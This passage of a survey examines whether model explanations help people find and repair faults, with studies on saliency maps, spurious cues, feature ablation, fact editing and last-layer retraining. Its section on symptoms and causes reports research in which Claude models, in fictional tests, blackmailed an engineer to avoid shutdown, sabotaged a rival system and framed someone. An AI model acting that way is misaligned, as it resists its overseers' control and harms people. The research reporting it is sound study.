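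### Planted faults in image classifiers

A fair test of whether understanding a model helps people find its faults would ask them to look for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Some of the classifiers had planted faults, and the others were sound. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's answers, and saliency maps made by one of three methods. They then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

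The researchers also checked, without involving the testers, whether saliency maps contained any sign of each fault. For example, they trained a network on pictures in which every bird was against the sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted scenes without animals into sky and bamboo with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

| Planted fault | Did saliency maps reveal it? | What the testers did |
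|---|---|---|
| Background goes with the label | Yes, they highlighted the background | Wavered (median ratings of 2 to 3) |
| Wrong labels on some training pictures | No, maps looked similar whether a picture's label was right or wrong | Rejected the model (1 to 2) because of its answers |
| Some weights reset to random values | Not with several methods, whose maps hardly changed when the upper layers were reset | Rejected the model because of its answers |
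| Pictures of a kind the model was not trained on | Unreliably, since the maps often looked like those of a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its answers |

Classifiers without faults got median ratings of 3 to 4. The testers were therefore good at rejecting three of the four kinds of faulty model, but they did so by noticing wrong answers, which required no maps. They were unsure about the background fault, which the maps revealed best. Most of them said the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

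The study compared kinds of map with each other, so it can't show how the testers would have done without any. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that people may have relied on the model's answers because they know what dogs look like, and might use explanations more in an unfamiliar subject. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on whether correct explanations help people for using pictures, where intuition can make up for a bad explanation, and for measuring how well people and machines performed together rather than how well people understood the model.

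### When nobody mentions the fault

A tester usually doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation. In its example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture, and she has no reason to suspect this.

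The researchers planted three kinds of spurious cue in X-rays and dog pictures: a tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with that cue. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue.

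Saliency maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when these were in the picture, but were much worse at revealing the blur. If the engineer inspects only X-rays without the tag, no map can highlight it. The maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. With the simplest method, maps scored 0.71 for the dog classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

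The researchers tried two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "has a hospital tag". It was less prone to false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes only when someone thought to test for them, and it did poorly on the blur even then. The other method, influence functions, ranks the training pictures by how much they affected an answer.

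They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group that the models might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other. The participants used the same scale from 1 to 5 as in the earlier study. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
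|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned, since a rating of 3 isn't a rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. This conclusion is fair, but the table can also be read as showing that explanations helped unwarned participants slightly. Without explanations, they gave the faulty model the same median rating as the sound one. With saliency maps or TCAV, they rated it a point lower. That difference is too small to stop a hospital from buying the model, but it might be enough to make a careful engineer investigate.

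The result is much weaker than in the husky experiment, where the cue was easier to see and the researchers asked the students directly how they thought the classifier told the animals apart.

### The photographer's tag

A famous discovery seems to contradict these results, because nobody had suspected the fault. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well by the usual scores.

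The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels of the picture. The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where the researchers found a tag giving the source of the photograph. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and distinguished them from the other classes.

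To test the suspicion, they then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's answer but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

This fault was unusually easy to discover. The tag was a small, distinct object that clearly had nothing to do with horses, so a highlighted corner needed little interpretation. It appeared in one in five horse pictures, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged picture about 89 percent of the time. The researchers also had a second model with good scores whose maps looked quite different, and they could check their guess by editing a few pictures.

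The same team missed a fault that lacked some of these advantages, although they had examined maps for all 20 classes of object by hand. Their network needed square pictures, so the software padded the edges of any that weren't square. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes by the resulting padding.

They found it with a program called SpRAy, which sorts saliency maps into groups with similar patterns. A person can then look at a few typical groups instead of thousands of maps. For the older model's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other signs of riding. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies the same general idea to five datasets and two kinds of network. The groups helped identify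 sets of pictures that contained a large share of a model's errors, so an auditor may at least be able to use them to decide where to start.

The horse case encouraged people to assume that when a map highlights a tag, the model relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this assumption. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

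Networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs. If saliency maps show what a model has learned, the maps for these networks should have highlighted the watermark much more than the maps for the other networks did.

The maps barely distinguished the networks. All five methods tested, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that importance, while training on informative rather than uninformative watermarks explained only 2 to 3 percent. The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without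 any watermarks.

The methods seem to have responded mainly to whatever stood out in the picture. A simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network at all produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed the numbers that encode light and dark, which leaves the picture unchanged. The networks were as accurate as before, but some methods now gave the area less importance when it contained a watermark than when it didn't.

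This doesn't overturn the discovery about horses, which is based on the cutting and pasting. The maps in that case also differed between the two models, but the models were of such different types that the difference is hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues used one type of network with standard settings, and they did find slightly more importance on the watermark when it was informative.

Saliency maps from many pictures may also give more information than a single map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined maps by the parts of the picture they highlighted, such as rock or water, for a model that had learned to recognise actions from their surroundings. These parts were generally less important in a less biased model. But an engineer who has only one model and a few maps that highlight a hospital tag should remove the tag and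 run the model again before concluding that the model relies on it.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misread accurate explanations. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted the risk of a disease from up to seven measurements. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, so the researchers could be sure the explanations were correct.

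For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

Participants were better at understanding what the explanations contained than at recognising what they left out. The bar charts and the plots of how two measurements affected the result were the easiest to understand, but people also drew more unsupported conclusions from them than from the other explanations. Counterfactuals and displays of the model itself were harder to understand but less misleading. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than people who recognised the explanations' limits.

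"Cannot infer" was the right answer for every statement of the second kind, so participants who were generally reluctant to choose it would have appeared to be over-reading. But that reluctance would not easily explain why participants did worse with some kinds of explanation than with others. Over-reading is a serious problem when diagnosing a model. A doctor who sees asthma near the top of an importance chart might assume that the model treats it as a danger, but a model that had learned the asthma rule could produce the same chart.

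Irrelevant information can also do harm. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8 percent of the time.

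The 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little besides each candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates, and charts of the candidate's scores. All this information was correct, but none of it showed which facts the model used.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the full rule.

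The researchers deliberately left out anything that would expose the model, such as a chart of feature importance, which would have shown only race and gender. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would use a relevant explanation. But it does show that people become less vigilant when a display looks thorough, and a real company could easily produce such a display without meaning to deceive anyone.

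Expertise may not do much to protect people from misreading explanation tools. Correll and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that even self-described AI experts habitually misread them. The results of Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study are consistent with this, since about half of the participants had trained models themselves.

Explanations from language models raise the same problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They found the model's own reasoning helpful in 56.5 percent of responses, the lowest rate for any kind of explanation in the study. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately, with no connection to how the model reached its answer. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse people were at detecting wrong answers. When people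 found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong.

The study concerns single answers, and people can spot a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with the model. But most diagnosis starts with wrong answers. The testers in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study rejected most of the faulty classifiers because they could see the mistakes, and a persuasive explanation can make mistakes harder to see.

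### Looking at the errors

A much easier way to diagnose a model is to look at what it gets wrong. If a company knows the weather in each of its test photographs, it can compare error rates in snow and sunshine without explaining the model. Often nobody has recorded such details, or thought of the group that matters. Slice discovery algorithms are meant to solve this by automatically finding groups of similar-looking pictures with many errors. A person then tries to describe what the pictures in a group have in common, such as stop signs in snow.

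*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these algorithms with 15 people and a model that detects everyday objects. For comparison, the people also saw random samples of the model's mistakes. The participants produced 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly. The researchers checked each hypothesis by finding up to 40 pictures that fitted it and measuring how often the model failed on them.

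People formed correct hypotheses more often when they saw groups of pictures chosen by the algorithms than when they saw random mistakes. But they still made errors similar to those people make when they misread explanations. People often described the same group differently, and a description that fitted more of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct. For example, most of the pictures in a group might show snow even though the model handles other snowy pictures well.

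Johnson and colleagues did not compare these tools with saliency maps or other explanations, so their results don't show which approach finds more faults. The sample was also small. But they did check each person's conclusion against the model's behaviour, a precaution that studies of explanations often omit.

Some faults cause no errors in the available data, so explanations can reveal them but looking at errors can't. The asthma rule was right about the hospitals' records, so sorting mistakes by diagnosis would not have exposed it. Even a fault that does cause errors can be hard to see in them. Suppose a test set contains 100 pictures of horses, 20 of them with the photographer's tag, and a model recognises all 20 of these and 60 of the rest. An auditor who studies the 20 mistakes will never see the tag, because the model got every tagged picture right. A saliency map of a tagged picture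 can draw attention to the tag.

The best way to test whether a model relies on a tag is usually to change the tag and see what happens, but someone has to suspect the tag first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran this test with the Ferrari, and Adebayo and colleagues used it in 2022 to establish which of their models were faulty. Clark and colleagues did something similar when they tested their networks on pictures with uninformative watermarks. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which revealed a reliance on the watermark that was barely visible in their saliency maps.

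### Letting people test their guesses

This suggests that explanations might work better if people could use them to form a guess and check it on the model. Some evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared two ways of finding an agent's faults. Some people watched videos that summarised its behaviour, while others used a tool called ASQ-IT to submit queries about its behaviour and watch the results.

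People who could submit queries were better at identifying the agent's faults than those who watched summaries. They were also more open to new hypotheses and revised their original ones, while those who watched summaries were less active and more frustrated. The advantage was clearer in how people explored than in their scores, so the evidence for better diagnosis is encouraging but modest.

An explanation also has to show people something they can't already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes estimating, before running an experiment, how much an explanation could improve on the decisions people make without it. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies in which an AI system helped people judge texts. For one task, deciding whether a text was positive or negative, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people could work out alone, which helps explain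 why they hadn't improved people's decisions. The value of explanations differed substantially between the two tasks.

The same reasoning fits the image studies. Testers who could already see that a classifier was mislabeling dogs had little to gain from a saliency map. Lapuschkin and colleagues gained a great deal from theirs because it highlighted a corner of the picture that everyone had ignored.

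## Does finding a fault show how to repair it?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their older classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. They could have tried to repair it by cropping the tags out of the training pictures, or by adding them to pictures of cars and sheep so that the tag no longer predicted a horse. They could also have penalised the model during training for using that corner, or looked for the part of the model that responded to the tag and disabled it. Knowing about the tag suggests all these repairs, but it doesn't show which would work or whether the model would still recognise horses afterwards.

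The repairs also require different information about the fault:

| What changes | Typical repair | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove, relabel or add cases | Which cases mislead the model, and what the right answers are |
| Features (the model's inputs) | Delete a variable or add a missing one | Which variable is at fault, and which others could stand in for it |
| Training objective | Penalise reliance on a cue | Where the cue is in each case, and how heavily to penalise it |
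| Internal parts | Edit a rule or weight, or switch off part of a network | Which parts carry the cue, and what else they do |

Even when the faulty part of a model is easy to see, as with the pneumonia model's asthma graph, the right replacement may have to come from outside the data.

Some repairs require a user to know that a result is wrong, but not why the tool produced it. Liu and colleagues describe a tool that matched news topics across three technology companies. A public relations manager saw that it had twice matched Microsoft's Xbox games to Yahoo's sports games. She undid one of the matches, and the tool recalculated both and correctly matched Yahoo's sports games to Google's.

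### Experts revising rules

Clancey had found that rules were hard to rewrite for anyone who didn't know the reasons behind them, even though they look like the easiest kind of model to repair. Webb and Wells (1995), in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, tried to make this easier with the Knowledge Factory, a tool for experts who had never built a rule-based system. They thought experts would often find it hard to formulate a correction but easy to judge a case. For each learned rule, the tool therefore lists the cases it gets right, the cases it gets wrong and the cases it misses. The expert can edit the rule directly, mark it as unacceptable, or supply a counterexample and have the program revise the rule to fit.

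A counterexample can leave several ways to revise a rule. Suppose a rule predicts a bad reaction to a drug in patients who are at most 12 years old and weigh at most 40 kilograms. If a 14-year-old who weighs 38 kilograms also reacts badly, the smallest change that covers this patient is to raise the age limit to 14. But if a 10-year-old who weighs 35 kilograms has no reaction, the expert could exclude this patient by lowering either limit. Webb and Wells point out that there is always a single smallest way to widen a rule but may be several equally small ways to narrow one. Their tool lists these options and lets the expert choose.

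The same problem arises when a rule makes no mistakes. If every patient who reacted badly was both young and light, a rule about age, a rule about weight and a rule about both may fit the records equally well. The program chooses among them more or less arbitrarily, but a pharmacologist may know that only weight matters. The tool will show her the alternatives if she asks.

Two other features of the tool address faults that changing a single rule cannot fix. Because several rules may apply to the same case, correcting one may leave the prediction wrong, so the tool also lists the cases that the whole rule set gets wrong. The expert can also add a missing attribute without starting again. The pneumonia records, for example, had no attribute for the care that patients later received. Webb and Wells describe these tools but report no trial, so their paper does not show how well experts repair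 rules with them.

### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested explanatory debugging with ordinary users in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. In this method, a system explains its predictions and the user repairs the model by correcting the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

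The program estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder:

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p and F over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labelled messages, and p is a small number, usually 1, that keeps the probability above zero. The user sees these probabilities as bars. Dragging a bar up raises p, which has the same effect as the word appearing more often.

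Suppose the program knows 100 words, and the labelled messages in each folder contain 400 words in total. "Goalie" appears three times under hockey and never under baseball, so its probabilities are 4/500 and 1/500. Each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If the user raises p for "goalie" under hockey to 5, the probability becomes 8/504, and the word multiplies the odds by about 7.9. The user can make this repair directly because the explanation shows the numbers the classifier uses.

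The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The table gives each group's averages. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

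| | With explanations | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 of the classifier they had built | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on their labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with explanations understood the classifier better and built a better one in the time they had. But as the last row shows, the classifiers from the group that only labelled messages beat the other group's when the researchers let them use every word in the labelled messages instead of just ten. Labelling about four times as many messages evidently made up for not knowing how the classifier worked.

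The explanations mainly saved effort. When Kulesza and colleagues compared participants after the same number of actions, those who only labelled were never ahead of those who had explanations. Saving effort matters when labelled cases are scarce, for example when someone wants to sort a colleague's hockey emails before the season ends. Understanding was modestly linked to repair, with a correlation of 0.28 between participants' understanding scores and their classifiers' F1 scores.

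### Penalising the wrong reasons

Users can't drag a bar for each pixel of a photograph. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the parts of each training case that should not matter, and then train the network to ignore them. Training minimises this total:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. In the middle part, which is new, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked input j of case n as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The last part is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

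Suppose a simple model looks for arthritis in knee X-rays using two inputs, joint damage and a hospital's tag. Both inputs equal 1 in a picture of an arthritic knee. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. An expert has marked the tag as irrelevant, and λ₁ is 0.1.

| | Relies on the tag | Relies on the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on joint damage | 0.2 | 2.0 |
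| Weight on tag | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability of arthritis | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Penalty for wrong reasons | 0.256 | 0.003 |
| Total, without the weight penalty | 0.361 | 0.108 |

The two models give the same answer and have the same penalty on large weights, so ordinary training would favor neither. Training with the new penalty favors the model that relies on the joint.

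Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each picture, with a shade that depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent on the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, the test score rose to about 96 percent, which is what the same network achieves on digits without squares.

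Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. If those data contain the same misleading cue, this procedure favours the faulty model. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but when the value was far too high, the network did no better than guessing.

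Marking every picture would be a lot of work, but it may not be necessary. In an artificial task that two rules could solve, marking 50 examples, or 0.2 percent of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training step included some of them. The researchers also tried a method that needs no marks. They trained one network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first had relied on most, so that an expert could choose among models that work for different reasons. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares.

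The method suits cues that an expert can point to and that the model should ignore completely. It is less useful for a blurred background, which covers most of the picture. It also wouldn't have repaired the pneumonia network, the example Ross and colleagues open with, because a network that ignored asthma would still understate the danger to patients who have it.

### Switching off features

Even if nobody can point to the cue in the input, it may be possible to find it inside the network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests a method called SHIFT on a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The classifier reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels fit gender as well as profession, and the classifier mostly learned gender.

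SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to divide the network's activity into features that people can read. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy and selects the most important, 67 in this case. The researchers looked at the passages that activated each of these features most strongly, and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and switched them off. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

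They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these four groups. The last column shows how often the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, which should be about 50 percent.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Worst-group accuracy | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
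| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

In the SHIFT experiment, understanding the fault was nearly enough to repair it. SHIFT performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by human judgment also worked at least as well as choosing them with a procedure that could use the balanced data.

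Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy by another 13 points, even though the labels still correlated perfectly with gender. Retraining probably helped because the gender features stayed off, so the classifier couldn't easily learn to use them again. Developers could similarly ablate a concept while fine-tuning a whole language model whose training data they cannot correct.

The main reservation is that the people who judged the features had also designed the experiment and knew that gender was the problem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* presents SHIFT as usable without knowing the cue in advance. Testing that claim would require judges who don't know the cue. Reading 67 features is also manageable, while reading the features of a much larger model might not be. The researchers could not interpret individual neurons in Pythia-70M, but later work by Cammarata and others suggests that neurons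 in newer models are easier to interpret, so sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

SHIFT is based on the assumption that a network should be changed where the problem was found. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts in language models and found that it did not hold (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*).

They located facts by causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then ran the noisy version again, but restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. If this raised the probability to 0.60, for example, those layers would have recovered (0.60 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 65 percent, of what the noise removed. A large recovery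 indicates that the layers carry the fact.

They then took 652 facts that GPT-J got right and used an editing method called ROME to replace each with a falsehood, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried each edit at nine of the model's 28 layers. Knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where developers normally use ROME on this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there.

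The result is less decisive than these figures suggest, because ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained less, 58.5 percent on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its benefit was clearest for an artificial kind of edit that they had designed to resemble causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

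Hase and colleagues suggest that a network builds up information over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model carries a fact without showing where an edit would work best. This also weakens a common way of confirming a diagnosis, in which researchers edit the part of a network they think is responsible for a behaviour and take the changed behaviour as proof. If the edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence that they found the right part.

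The study covers simple facts and models of up to six billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Its authors think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually. The study is also consistent with the SHIFT result. SHIFT switches off features chosen for their effect on the answer, whereas ROME writes a new fact over an old one, and the two tasks may well depend on location to different degrees.

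### Retraining the last layer

A repair that requires hardly any knowledge of the network poses a stronger challenge to diagnosis. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95 percent of the training pictures, waterbirds appeared against water and landbirds against land. The networks did badly on the exceptions, apparently because they had learned the backgrounds instead of the birds.

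The networks had learned features of both the bird and the background. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, a network trained on these pictures scored 93.7 percent on the type of bird it classified less accurately, compared with 95.5 percent for a network trained only on birds against grey. The fault was mainly in the last layer, which adds up the evidence from the earlier features and gave too much weight to the background.

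The repair replaces only the last layer of the network, training a new one on a small set of pictures in which each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. On a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. These results roughly matched those of the best methods that retrain the whole network, and training a last layer takes minutes.

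Nobody had to find the neurons that respond to water, but someone had to know that the background was the problem to assemble the balanced pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues mention later work by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that relaxes this requirement by taking training examples that were set aside and giving extra weight to those the network gets wrong, whatever the reason.

The repair can only use what the network has already learned. In one test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and one digit always appeared with cars and the other with trucks. The digit was so much easier to learn that the network learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to fix the problem. Balanced data may also be impossible to get. In the biographies used to train the classifier in the SHIFT experiment, all the nurses were women. In the pneumonia project,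 adding more asthmatic patients from the same hospitals would only have repeated the error.

A model's score may also improve while part of the fault remains. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin. Nearly half of the harmless growths had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, but none of the cancers did. To balance the data, the researchers pasted patches into some of the cancer pictures.

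| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

In pictures without a patch, the network now found far more of the cancers but also mistook more harmless growths for cancer. Maps of its activity suggested that it still responded to the patch in some pictures. Le and colleagues traced this to neurons that respond to the growth when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. A new last layer can keep or drop such a neuron but can't separate its response to the growth from its response to the patch.

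They warn that the maps themselves may be inaccurate, and Clark and colleagues' later experiments with watermarks support that warning. The accuracy figures don't depend on the maps. After the repair, the network was still 13 points more accurate on cancers with a patch than on cancers without one, so the patch probably still affected its answers. The network may have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer, since only the cancers had them. In that case, the balanced data would have replaced one spurious cue with another.

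### Symptoms and causes

The faults discussed so far were spurious cues or single facts, and the researchers knew what they wanted to remove. When a language model behaves badly in one situation, the right repair is harder to identify, because the behaviour may be the whole fault or a symptom of something broader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competing system's work or framed someone for a crime.

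The researchers considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these. In the third case, the model would fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They concluded that the third cause was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the character Claude and not to AIs in general.

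Researchers compared several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often it misbehaved across three kinds of test.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
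| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little until they included the reasons for it. Even examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases, and they used about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that rewriting misbehaviour fell only to 19 percent.

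Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate automated audits of other situations, whereas the model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases before releasing it, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still think it reasonable for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one trick, so choosing a repair requires knowing how broad the fault is.

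The success of the advice fits their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, just as a successful edit doesn't prove where a model stores a fact. Better evidence is that the models continued to improve with later training, which should have made them worse if it had been causing the problem. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, so this kind of success may not be typical.

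### Checking a repair

A repair should be tested on data where the cue doesn't predict the right answer. On ordinary test data, a successful repair can lower accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their bird classifier, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training pictures, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. A developer who looked only at that figure would have kept the faulty model. Scoring each group separately avoids this mistake. So does altering the cue and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, though the pasted patches show that the alteration has to look natural.

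The check should also cover what the repair was not meant to change. Hase and colleagues scored each edit in three ways. If someone edits a model to say that Paris is in Italy, the model should give the new answer to both the original question and reworded versions of it, but it should still say that Marseille is in France. Similarly, a doctor deciding whether to use the repaired skin classifier would want to know that it raises more false alarms.

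A repair should be checked on some tests that weren't used to design it. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and compared them on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Even a set that looked nothing like those tests could have scored best partly by chance, so the separate audits are more convincing than the fall from 22 percent to 1 percent.

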